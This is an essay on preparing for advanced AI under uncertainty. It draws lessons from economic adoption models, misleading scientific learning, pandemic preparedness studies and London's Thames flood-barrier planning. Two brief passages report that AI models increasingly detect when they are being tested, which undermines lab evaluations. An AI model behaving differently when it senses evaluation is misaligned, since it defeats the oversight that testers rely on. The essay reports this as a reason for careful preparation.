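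Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. If μ is the chance at the start and λ is the yearly rate at which a coming disaster strikes, then the chance that one is still on its way after *t* quiet years is

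μe^(−λ*t*) / (μe^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ).

They start with a 20% chance of disaster, about double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser disasters. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. On these numbers, a few years without a disaster would barely lower the chance. It would fall to about 8% after 20 such years and 3% after 40.

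Society should therefore adopt the new technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement lengthens the path because, in this model, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay takes little away from very large long-run gains. But in sectors where the damage would be small compared with output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

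The dates depend heavily on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which means early adopters gain nothing at first. By their formula, no sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the 2.6% case. AI is already useful, so the 40-year figure is a poor guide to policy, though the reasons for adopting it gradually may still hold.

Without regulation, companies in the model adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this by taxing each sector according to the harm it might do. If such taxes aren't possible, it could let low-risk sectors go ahead and hold back the most dangerous ones until the technology looks safer. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption may be best if regulation or something else can prevent misuse, so good preparation could allow a society to use AI sooner.

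The economist Joshua Gans disputes this model's assumption that people learn about AI's harms simply because time passes, as if researchers could find them all in a laboratory. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he argues that many harms come to light only when people use AI in the real world. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives the example of whether AI will replace workers.

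A simplified version of Gans's model, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. In the first period society loses 0.2 on average by using it, since 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But using it widely reveals whether it is harmful. If it is harmless, society gains 1 in the second period. If it is harmful, society stops. The average total is

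−0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.5,

so society should accept a loss at first in order to learn. If it couldn't stop, it would lose 0.2 on average in both periods, and would do better never to adopt AI widely.

The table gives Gans's results on how the chance to learn should change the initial speed of adoption. An optimist here is someone who expects AI's benefits to exceed its damage on average.

| How people learn | People can undo adoption | They can't, and start as optimists | They can't, and start as pessimists |
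|---|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower | Faster |
| In the lab | No change | Slower | No change |

Surprisingly, even for pessimists who can't undo adoption, a limited rollout may teach them enough to justify the risk, as long as they aren't too pessimistic. In a June 2024 article in Business and Finance, Gans argued for small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a related idea, beta testing, which can reveal problems before general release. They find that an unregulated market is unlikely to deal with AI's risks in the way that is best for society.

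No single row of the table fits AI as a whole. Researchers can't learn in a laboratory what AI will do to the job market, but they should test there whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, because the alternative is to wait for an outbreak. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes laboratory tests less reliable where people most need them.

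Gans also assumes that a regulator who sees harm in the first period can act on it in the second. Acting requires the staff, information and legal powers that Winter and Bullock want governments to build in advance. Learning from use is a weak reason to skip that preparation, though it is a good reason to let people use AI while governments prepare.

Gans does recommend some preparation, including spending on social security, education and computer security as insurance against possible harms. In the model, a government that can limit the damage from AI has less need to find out quickly whether the damage will happen. Gans also suggests a digital library of historical records, with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that people can later tell genuine records from AI forgeries. The library has to be built before good forgeries become common, because a time stamp added after that can't show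 that a record predates them.

### When new evidence misleads

The discussion so far has assumed that more evidence eventually brings people closer to the truth. The formulas never give information a negative value because they calculate that value from the decision-maker's own probabilities. But if the decision-maker's model of the world is wrong, new evidence can make things worse. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster, who study climate change, use the term "negative learning" for scientific beliefs moving away from the right answer over time. This matters in their field because many have been influenced by the view that governments should postpone action until they know more, as *Learning and climate change*, by O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, notes.

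One of their cases is the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. By the 1970s scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in aerosol sprays, were destroying it. Better models then made the danger look smaller, and by 1984 they projected that total ozone would eventually fall by only 2–4% if emissions stayed at their 1980 level, according to the *Electronic Supplementary Material* to the three researchers' study. Nobody had yet observed a fall in total ozone, and many governments decided to wait and learn. Industry opposition, doubts about substitutes and fading public concern also held them back.

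In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jon Shanklin reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had dropped by about 30%. Three years earlier, a US National Academy of Sciences assessment had suggested a global loss of 5–9% over a hundred years if CFC use kept growing. According to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, no study had predicted losses in that part of the atmosphere. The models had mostly left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles. In *Learning about ozone depletion*, Crutzen and Oppenheimer (2008) think science is especially likely to mislead policymakers when researchers have few observations and a simplified model of a complex system.

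Forecasts can also be too optimistic about a technology. In the mid-1970s, even the US Atomic Energy Commission's lowest projection of American nuclear capacity in 2000 was more than eight times too high. The commission had also expected power from future plants to cost about a fifth of what it actually did.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster also simulated negative learning. They took a standard model of the climate and the economy and added a process that amplifies warming, which the scientists in the simulation don't know about. These scientists see more warming than they expected and conclude that the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. In most runs, their estimates converge on the wrong value. Because the hidden process doesn't behave like higher sensitivity, they still predict too little warming. In one run, their forecasts for a hundred years ahead are worse in 2080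 than in 2000, despite decades more data. Governments therefore cut emissions too little, at an expected cost of $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars.

The researchers built the simulation to go wrong, so it can't show how often this happens. In the same run, the error in forecasting one fixed year, 2150, did shrink as the data came in. Negative learning means that a forecast can become narrower without becoming more accurate, but it is no reason to assume that things are worse than the forecasts suggest. When the hidden process dampened warming instead, governments cut emissions too much.

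Even when a narrower range is accurate, the right response may not be obvious. *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action* (2026) looks at how the UN's climate panel narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. A policymaker who simply accepted the new range would have become less willing to act, but one who properly combined it with earlier beliefs might have become more willing.

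AI forecasters have few observations and simple models, so negative learning is a real possibility for them too. It is too soon to say whether any of Kokotajlo's date changes was a mistake, but a government that waited because of the later dates would have lost time it may need.

### Paying for news that changes nothing

People sometimes wait for news even when it can't help them. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine being tired at the end of term and having the chance to buy a cheap five-day holiday in Hawaii. They could buy it, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for two days. Some had to imagine that they had just passed an exam, others that they had failed it, and others that they would get the result before the two days were up.

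According to *Classical Logical versus Quantum Conceptual Thought* (2008), 54% of those who had passed bought the holiday, as did 57% of those who had failed. Only 32% of those who didn't know whether they had passed bought it. Most of the rest chose to pay the $5 and wait.

This seems to break the sure-thing principle, which holds that someone who would make the same choice whatever the news should also make it without knowing the news. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) quotes Tversky and Shafir's explanation that people want a reason for what they do. A student who has passed can treat the holiday as a reward and one who has failed can treat it as a consolation, but a student who doesn't yet know the result has no clear reason to go.

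For some students, $5 may have been a fair price for learning the result. Different students answered each version, so some may have wanted the holiday only to celebrate and others only to recover, and their choice would have depended on the result.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, part of FORRT's public record of replications, lists a 2021 attempt by Ziano and colleagues with 890 participants. That study replicated the holiday result, with a strength of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 in the original. It did not replicate another finding by Tversky and Shafir, that people were less willing to repeat a gamble if they didn't know whether they had won the first round. *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017) also tested the gamble and found no effect among men.

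The offer to wait may be part of the cause. *A Quantum-Conceptual Explanation of Violations of Expected Utility in Economics* (2010) describes experiments in which the effect disappeared when researchers removed the $5 option but still kept the exam result from participants. If the offer does contribute, governments could be especially prone to the effect, because a minister can nearly always commission another study. People may also grow attached to information they are already due to receive. In a study that Clearer Thinking's *Report #9* successfully replicated, people valued information of no practical use more highly once researchers had assigned it to them.

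Nobody has shown that governments delay AI policy for these reasons, and students imagining a holiday are in a very different situation from ministers setting policy. But Tversky and Shafir also found that people followed the sure-thing principle once they realised what they would choose under each outcome. Before deciding to wait for a forecast, officials can write down what they would do if the forecast date were 2028 and what they would do if it were 2040. If they would start training inspectors now in both cases, they don't need the forecast to make that decision.

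## What pandemics show about planning from past events

Preparation for AI is hard to judge because the events that would test it haven't happened yet, but Covid-19 has already tested preparation for pandemics. Governments had plans, budgets and published readiness scores before it arrived, and researchers have since compared them with what happened.

### Britain's influenza plan

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (2024), concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The country's pandemic plan dated from 2011, two years after the World Health Organization announced an influenza pandemic, and it assumed that the next one would be influenza too. The next two health secretaries failed to update the plan, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, and the country came to rely too much on vaccines and antiviral drugs that would not work against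 Covid.

Hallett's report found that a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable" (The National, 2024). Better preparation might have reduced the deaths and economic damage, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. But an inquiry has the benefit of hindsight, which raises the question of what officials could have learned from the historical record before 2020.

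Hallett's table of past pandemics begins with the "Russian flu" of 1889 to 1894, which killed about a million people worldwide and 132,000 in Britain. Despite the name, scientists still don't know whether influenza or a coronavirus caused it. Influenza caused the next four, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. (HIV spreads so differently that it needs separate plans.) Laplace's rule of succession also covers events that have happened before. If *k* of the last *n* cases were of a certain kind, the chance that the next one will be is

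(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

With five past pandemics, the chance that the next would be a coronavirus was 1/7, or 14%, if the Russian flu was influenza, and 2/7, or 29%, if it was a coronavirus. Five cases are too few to make either figure reliable, and neither accounts for SARS, a coronavirus that had spread to several countries in 2003. But nothing in the record justified a figure near zero. It was reasonable for planners to put influenza first, but they should also have planned for other diseases.

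The officials did prepare, so they were not making the argument from precedent. They used precedent to choose what to prepare for, but they treated the most common kind of pandemic as the only kind. They could have guarded against this mistake without predicting a coronavirus, because spare hospital beds would have helped against either virus.

### Growthers and base-raters

In March 2020 Tyler Cowen, who would later recommend agnosticism about AI, described two camps with different views of the coronavirus in a Bloomberg Opinion column. The "growthers" looked at the number of cases, which by some estimates was doubling about every seven days. At that rate, a thousand cases become about a million in ten weeks. If a measure takes four weeks to put in place, there are 16 times as many cases when it starts as when the government chose it. Cowen found this way of thinking most common among people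 in mathematics, finance and technology.

The "base-raters" asked how often such things had happened before. SARS and Ebola had mostly died out, and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were distant memories. Base-raters accepted that cases were growing exponentially but still thought the worst scenarios unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen saw merit in this because forecasting research has shown that base rates often beat expert opinion. But base rates had been no help in foreseeing the 2008 financial crisis. Cowen didn't know which camp was wiser, but admitted he was growing more concerned.

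An estimate can combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose one new outbreak in 20 becomes a pandemic, and weeks of steady doubling in several countries are ten times as likely in outbreaks that become pandemics as in those that don't. The odds of a pandemic start at 1 to 19. Seeing the doubling multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 19, or a probability of about 34%. It would be a mistake to stay at 5% despite the new cases, or to be certain of disaster when outbreaks like SARS and Ebola didn't become pandemics.

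People whose forecasts are usually right can still make bad decisions. The Money Illusion's *Michael Fumento and Nouriel Roubini*, a blog post about the coronavirus, points out that most outbreaks aren't catastrophic, so people who habitually dismiss them will usually be right. If one outbreak in 20 is catastrophic, they will be right 95% of the time. But suppose an early response costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50 if the outbreak is catastrophic. Responding to all 20 outbreaks costs 20 and saves 50, so people who never respond end up 30 worse off than people who always do.

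In the same weeks, other people, like the doctors in Scott Alexander's reply to Cowen, treated a lack of evidence as a sign of safety. Waiting for evidence is especially dangerous when a threat is growing. If deaths come three weeks after infections and infections double weekly, then by the time the first deaths appear, there are eight times as many new infections each week as when those people were infected.

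Some people had enough evidence and still didn't speak up. On February 4, 2020, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told a worried friend that flu was the greater risk. By late March both of the friend's parents had Covid. Aaronson apologised in *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020) for being too afraid of ridicule to warn friends about exponential growth. People who expect to be laughed at for worrying have a reason to ask for more evidence than they need.

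### Research that was ready in time

Vaccines are the clearest case of preparation that worked. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Covid vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year based on officially reported Covid deaths, or almost 20 million after allowing for unreported deaths.

Some of the most widely used covid-19 vaccines contain mRNA, a molecule that instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) traced the public money behind these vaccines by identifying the scientists responsible for the key inventions and searching for government grants and contracts that had directly supported the work. The US government spent at least $337 million from 1985 to 2019 and another $31.6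 billion from January 2020 to March 2022, so only about 1% of the total came before the pandemic. The later spending included $29.2 billion to buy vaccines.

None of that 1% was for Covid, which didn't exist until the very end of the period:

- The US Department of Defense funded CureVac, a German company that began the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine in 2013, against rabies.
- A US agency that funds defences against health emergencies gave Moderna $148 million in 2016 for a vaccine against Zika.
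- Scientists studying why a 1966 vaccine against a common lung virus had failed learned that vaccines work better if they target a viral protein before it changes shape to enter a cell. In 2016 researchers worked out that earlier shape for a human coronavirus, and in 2020 they did the same for the Covid virus within weeks.

Experience with other diseases also helped BioNTech and Moderna. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compared them with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. Both had spent years on the technology and on trials against other diseases. The Department of Defense had also started a programme in 2016 to produce antibody treatments quickly, working with influenza, Zika and the coronavirus MERS, and it redirected that work to Covid in early 2020.

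Saving 20 million lives took more than $337 million. Lalani and colleagues consider that figure a substantial underestimate. It leaves out $5.9 billion in indirectly related grants and money from private companies and other countries, such as Canada and Germany. The early research also couldn't have saved anyone without the billions that governments later spent on trials and doses.

The $337 million also counts only research that turned out to be useful. According to another study, which Lalani and colleagues cite, the US National Institutes of Health spent $17.2 billion on all vaccine technologies before 2020, of which $943 million went to mRNA. Nobody could have known in 2000 which technology would matter most 20 years later, so $17.2 billion is a fairer estimate of the cost of being ready. But even that is much less than the US government later spent on the vaccines themselves.

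### What faster vaccines would have been worth

The first Covid vaccination outside a trial took place on December 8, 2020. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. For Covid, that would have meant starting vaccination on April 20, 2020, 232 days earlier. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) modelled the effect of this earlier start in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*.

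Barnsley and colleagues fitted a model of each country's pandemic to estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times), then simulated starting vaccination 232 days earlier. In the main scenario, each country distributes vaccines as it really did and keeps its restrictions for as long as it really did. Earlier vaccination would have prevented another 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or about 36,000 for each day sooner. The researchers valued the years of life saved at $14.35 trillion.

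If governments had instead used the earlier vaccines to lift restrictions sooner, the vaccines would have averted 5.76 million deaths, worth $11.6 trillion, and each country would have had on average 70 fewer days of restrictions. With better manufacturing and health systems, countries could have made and delivered enough of the faster vaccines to raise the number of deaths averted in the main scenario to about 11 million.

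These are estimates of the benefit only. To judge what the ability to make vaccines this fast is worth in advance, one also needs the chance of a pandemic and the chance that the effort succeeds. Suppose a pandemic as bad as Covid comes once a century, and an attempt to build the 100-day capability has only a 10% chance of working. The expected benefit per year is then

0.01 × 0.1 × $14.35 trillion ≈ $14 billion.

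So the world could spend up to $14 billion a year on the attempt and still break even on average, although the money would very probably achieve nothing in any given year. With the $11.6 trillion figure, the limit is about $12 billion, before counting the value of fewer restrictions. Including smaller pandemics would raise the limit, and discounting benefits that come decades later would lower it.

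The benefit is uncertain. Barnsley and colleagues assumed that scientists could have made an effective vaccine in 100 days, and that people and the virus would have behaved much as they did. They note that people might have been less careful if they knew a vaccine was coming, or that variants able to evade immunity might have appeared sooner. Most of the $14.35 trillion is the value placed on people's lives, which no finance ministry would receive as revenue. CEPI, which proposed the 100-day goal, funded the study, though the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it.

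Almost all the work needed to meet such a goal has to happen before the outbreak. Barnsley and colleagues list libraries of candidate vaccines, networks of hospitals ready to run trials, and factories that can switch quickly to a new product. A government that waits to see which virus arrives can't build these in 100 days.

### Did better-prepared countries do better?

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for outbreaks. It covers prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", meaning political, social and other conditions that make a country more vulnerable.

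The first comparisons of the scores with Covid deaths were embarrassing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the two in major European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with fewer deaths.

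Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues studied 177 countries in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (The Lancet, 2022). After adjusting for conditions that governments mostly can't change quickly, they found no meaningful link between scores on preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Burundi and the Dominican Republic had low scores but did well on both measures. Bollyky and colleagues add that the indices' designers meant them to find gaps in a country's defences, not to predict how a pandemic would go.

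Simple comparisons of Covid death rates can make a prepared country look worse than it is. If one country loses 2,000 people per million and records 90% of the deaths, its official figure is 1,800 per million. If another loses 3,000 per million but records only 20%, its official figure is 600. The first country appears to have done three times as badly, although its true death rate was a third lower. Age also distorts the comparison, because rich countries tend to be better prepared but also have older populations, and Covid was far more dangerous to the old.

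Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both. They used estimates of excess deaths, which depend less on whether doctors diagnosed Covid. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid at the American rate:

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US death rate at age *i* × population at age *i*).

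A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many deaths as American death rates would predict for its age structure. The correlation between excess deaths and the index was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. Among countries with similar incomes, each extra five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The global average ratio was 1.79.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows a similar change as corrections are added. After 300 days, a ten-point higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. The association became 7% fewer deaths after a correction for missing data, and 10% fewer after a further correction for age. Only the last figure came close to statistical significance.

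These results make the early findings look much less damning, but they don't settle the matter. The two largest studies differ in several ways.

| | Bollyky and colleagues | Ledesma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 177 | 183 |
| Period | January 2020 to September 2021 | January 2020 to December 2021 |
| Outcome | Infections per person, and deaths per infection | Excess deaths, relative to the number expected from age |
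| Adjustments | Income for both outcomes; also altitude and season for infections, and age, weight and smoking for deaths | Age and income |
| Link with the index | None | Higher scores went with fewer deaths |

Looking at infections and deaths per infection separately may hide a modest effect. If preparation cut each by 10%, it would cut total deaths by 19%, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but each reduction might be too small to detect on its own. Bollyky and colleagues also removed the differences that income could explain before they looked at preparedness. Richer countries tend to be better prepared, so this may have removed part of the effect of preparedness too.

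A more serious weakness is that the result in Ledesma and colleagues depends on excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. The link disappeared when they used estimates from the WHO or The Economist instead. They reply that those estimates rely more on reported deaths, which would bring back the original problem. But the institute's estimates for countries with poor records come partly from a model based on other information about each country, and that model could itself produce some of the link. According to the GHS Index website, the research team included researchers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index.

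There is some evidence that prepared countries did better, but it is weaker than Ledesma and colleagues' conclusion that preparation is "effective in reducing mortality". Comparisons between countries can't rule out that well-governed countries both prepare more and lose fewer people for other reasons. The risk environment had the strongest link with deaths in their study, and it was the only category whose link remained after the change of data. The United States had the highest overall score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had lower mortality ratios. Ledesma and colleagues blame this result on differing state policies, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public.

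Trust may explain part of the gap between capacity and results. Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections in countries where people trusted their government, and fewer still where they trusted one another. If these links are causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40%. People are more likely to stay at home or get vaccinated if they believe the advice and expect others to follow it.

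The 40% figure is easy to overinterpret. Low trust tends to go with inequality and corruption, which could themselves cause infections, and no government knows how to raise trust to Danish levels. Trust also had no link with the share of infected people who died. But a plan that depends on public cooperation is less useful where people don't believe the government, and counting laboratories or hospital beds won't show whether they do.

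### Panic and neglect

Public health experts often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it is over. US spending on Ebola shows the panic. Lalani and colleagues report that the National Institutes of Health spent $220 million on an Ebola vaccine from 2004 to 2013, or about $22 million a year. In 2015, after a major epidemic in west Africa, the NIH and two other US agencies spent about $1.1 billion on defences against Ebola. Because the 2015 figure covers more than vaccines, the real increase was less than fiftyfold, but it was still very large.

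Panic can lead to useful preparation. After that epidemic, the WHO began a voluntary programme to assess how ready countries were for outbreaks. More than 100 countries took part, and more than 60 drew up national plans to fix the gaps.

A government can neglect preparation even after it has found the problems, as Britain's did. In 2016 it rehearsed its response to a pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. By 2019 it was two years behind schedule in carrying out the resulting recommendations, The Week reports, and preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal delayed the work further. Officials who should have been preparing for a pandemic worked instead on the EU exit, which had a deadline. Politicians have little incentive to prevent this, since voters seem to reward them for responding to disasters rather than for preparing, as Cowen noted in a Marginal Revolution post (2020).

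Hallett wants a new pandemic strategy and a nationwide exercise to test it at least every three years. A fixed schedule gives officials a reason to return to the subject when there is no outbreak. But exercises may do little by themselves. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, countries that scored better on rehearsing their plans did not have clearly lower deaths. This may be because a rehearsal only helps if somebody then has to fix the problems it reveals, as Cygnus suggests.

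### What carries over to AI

Pandemics have happened often enough to give a base rate for estimating the chance of another. Counting Covid, there were six from 1889 to 2020, or about one every 22 years. If that rate continues, the chance of at least one in any decade is a little over a third. This record supports Hallett's statement, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), that there will be a next time. Advanced AI has no such base rate, so nobody can calculate a similar figure for a loss of control over it, and any break-even calculation for AI would be less reliable than the one for vaccines.

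Pathogens also come in known families. Scientists could prepare for the Covid virus by studying its relatives, because a protein in one coronavirus works much like the same protein in another. Methods for testing today's AI models may similarly carry over to later ones, but there is less reason to count on it because AI models, unlike viruses, can increasingly detect when people are testing them.

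Countries could also learn from one pandemic before the next, though only after many people had died. The AI Futures Project wants to prepare for the possibility that people will get only one chance to handle the greatest risk from AI. If there is only one chance, an inquiry like Hallett's would have to happen before the disaster and draw its evidence from exercises and near misses.

The vaccine research is the most encouraging precedent for preparing without a forecast. It worked because the researchers developed methods they could adapt to many viruses, including one that nobody had named. Teams that can test unfamiliar AI models, or hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail, would be useful in the same way. A government that prepared only for AI-assisted hacking, because it has already seen that harm, would repeat the mistake Britain made with its influenza plan.

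The dispute over the index also has a lesson for reading AI incident reports. Countries that counted their dead carefully looked worse than countries that didn't. Likewise, an AI company that tests its models thoroughly and reports every failure will seem more dangerous than one that barely tests them. Anyone who uses incident reports to compare companies, or to decide whether the risk is growing, needs to know how hard each company looked for failures.

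## What climate adaptation shows about building under wide forecasts

Engineers who prepare for climate change face much the same problem as people who prepare for AI. A drain or a sea wall may last a century, so they have to size it now for a future climate that scientists can forecast only within a wide range. This work, called adaptation, means changing what people build and where they live so that a warmer climate does less harm. Some adaptation plans are old enough that governments have already had to revise them.

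### Five kinds of measure for an uncertain climate

In *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008), the economist Stéphane Hallegatte argues that engineers can't simply take their design figures from a climate model, because no single model is reliable enough and the information they need probably won't arrive soon. He recommends five kinds of measures that do reasonably well across many possible climates. Most of the examples in the table come from the slides for a later talk (Hallegatte 2010).

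| Class | Example | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret: pays off even if the climate doesn't change | Better building standards | Dearer homes, and inspectors to enforce the rules |
| Reversible | Keeping new homes off land that may flood | Scarcer and more expensive housing |
| Cheap safety margin | Oversized drains in Copenhagen | Wasted if the extra rain never comes |
| Institutional | Insurance and long-term planning | Needs money and staff every year, and can decay unnoticed |
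| Shorter-lived | Houses in hurricane zones that owners expect to replace sooner | More frequent rebuilding |

Copenhagen's water managers sized new drains for 70% more run-off than the city had at the time. They couldn't calculate the right figure, but a wider pipe costs little more when the trench is already open. If, for example, the wider pipe adds 5% to the cost, and digging up the street later to replace a narrow one would cost as much as the original job, then the wider pipe is worth buying when the chance of needing it is more than 5%, ignoring interest.

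Preparing can still turn out to be a waste. Hallegatte's slides describe a scenario in which Paris decides how much to adapt from 2010 until better information arrives in 2025. If the city invests and the climate stays mild, it loses the money. If it doesn't invest and the climate becomes hot, residents pay more for energy and are less comfortable, and the city has to spend heavily to refit its buildings.

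The classes can also conflict. Strict building standards make houses last longer, but the shorter-lived class favors houses that don't tie people to one place for a century. The slides put a question mark after "Building strong". A later paper by Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, concludes that no single method of choosing is best in every case, and that the right one depends on a project's lifetime, cost and vulnerability.

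### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Some measures are too large to be cheap or easy to reverse. London depends on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that closes the river to storm surges from the North Sea. After a catastrophic flood in 1953, officials took until the late 1960s to choose a site. Construction began in 1974 and the barrier opened in 1984, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026). Its designers meant it to protect London until 2030 against a surge with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year.

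The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the government approved in 2012, sets out how to protect London from future flooding. Reeder and Ranger explain how the planners developed it in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* The planners started with the existing defences and asked how much the water would have to rise before each part failed, whereas the usual method starts with a climate forecast and works out what to build. At one level the walls and embankments reach their limit. At another the barrier no longer meets its one-in-a-thousand standard, and higher still even a modified barrier fails. At a rise of about 5 metres, it becomes difficult to protect London in its present form, and people might have to abandon some areas.

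The planners turned to forecasts only after this. They first tested the plan against a rise in extreme water levels of up to 4.2 metres by 2100, a deliberately pessimistic figure based on expert judgement. Later modelling cut that upper limit to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 0.9 metres. The near-term recommendations stayed the same, because maintaining the defences and preparing to raise them made sense at any of these levels.

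The plan then branches into seven options for later in the century, which the Environment Agency lists in *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The agency could upgrade the existing barrier, with or without four areas of marsh to hold flood water. It could build a new barrier further downstream, at either of two sites. Or it could build a barrier with locks and a second set of gates, either at one of those sites or by converting the existing barrier. The agency expects London to need locks by 2120 whichever option it picks, because the gates would have to close too often for ships to get through without them. None of the cheaper options rules out adding locks.

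The Environment Agency watches ten indicators to decide when to act, including sea level, storm surges, river flows, the condition of the walls, how often the barrier closes, and how many people live on the flood plain. It checks them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The required heights of the defences are fixed and only the dates for raising them change, so people who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on what to build.

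The dates have to allow for lead time. A replacement barrier could take 30 years to plan and build, about as long as the first one did. According to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), the sea in the estuary rose by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate it would rise 11 centimetres in 30 years, so the agency would have to start while the sea was still at least 11 centimetres below the level at which the present barrier would become inadequate. If the rate tripled, the margin would have to be 32 centimetres. A fixed water level is therefore a poor trigger for starting work when the rise is accelerating, unless the planners allow for the acceleration.

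### What the reviews changed

The first five-year review, which the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) summarises, changed none of the dates. Sea level had risen slightly faster than the plan projected, but barrier closures showed no trend, although the winter of 2013–14 was exceptionally busy. The agency lacked data on waves and could not accurately measure tidal habitat. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* shows that the full update in 2023 changed much more.

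| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time to plan that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise defences upstream | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's future | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Options for the barrier | Two favoured | All still open |

After ten years of learning, the agency still did not know which option was best. The costs and benefits were closer together than it had thought. It did learn that it had less time to choose and that planning takes longer than it had assumed.

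The schedule was questioned again in August 2026, when The Greenwich Wire relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers London might need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060. The agency's published plan has one operating by 2070. If construction takes the full 30 years, a barrier chosen in 2040 would open in 2070, ten to twenty years too late. Publicly, the agency said only that it was assessing options, including upgrading or replacing the barrier.

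The barrier's immediate problem is wear, which a planner who tracked only sea level would have missed. It is closing more often than its designers expected, and closures may reach 50 a year by 2035. According to Brand and Haigh, an average of 50 a year is the most that leaves enough time for maintenance.

Planners can also notice a problem without having the money to solve it. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, reports that replacing the barrier could cost at least £20 billion, more than twice earlier public estimates, and that nobody has settled how to fund it. Keeping the options open also costs money, because until the agency chooses one, it needs rights to the land for all of them, in an estuary where land is in great demand.

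The range of sea-level forecasts widens greatly after 2100. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports on a study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol, which projects a rise around Britain of 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100, but more than 15 metres by 2300 in a bad case where ice sheets become unstable. Fifteen metres is three times the level at which London becomes hard to protect at all. The Thames plan doesn't include a way to handle that much, but planners can still decide which walls to raise by 2040.

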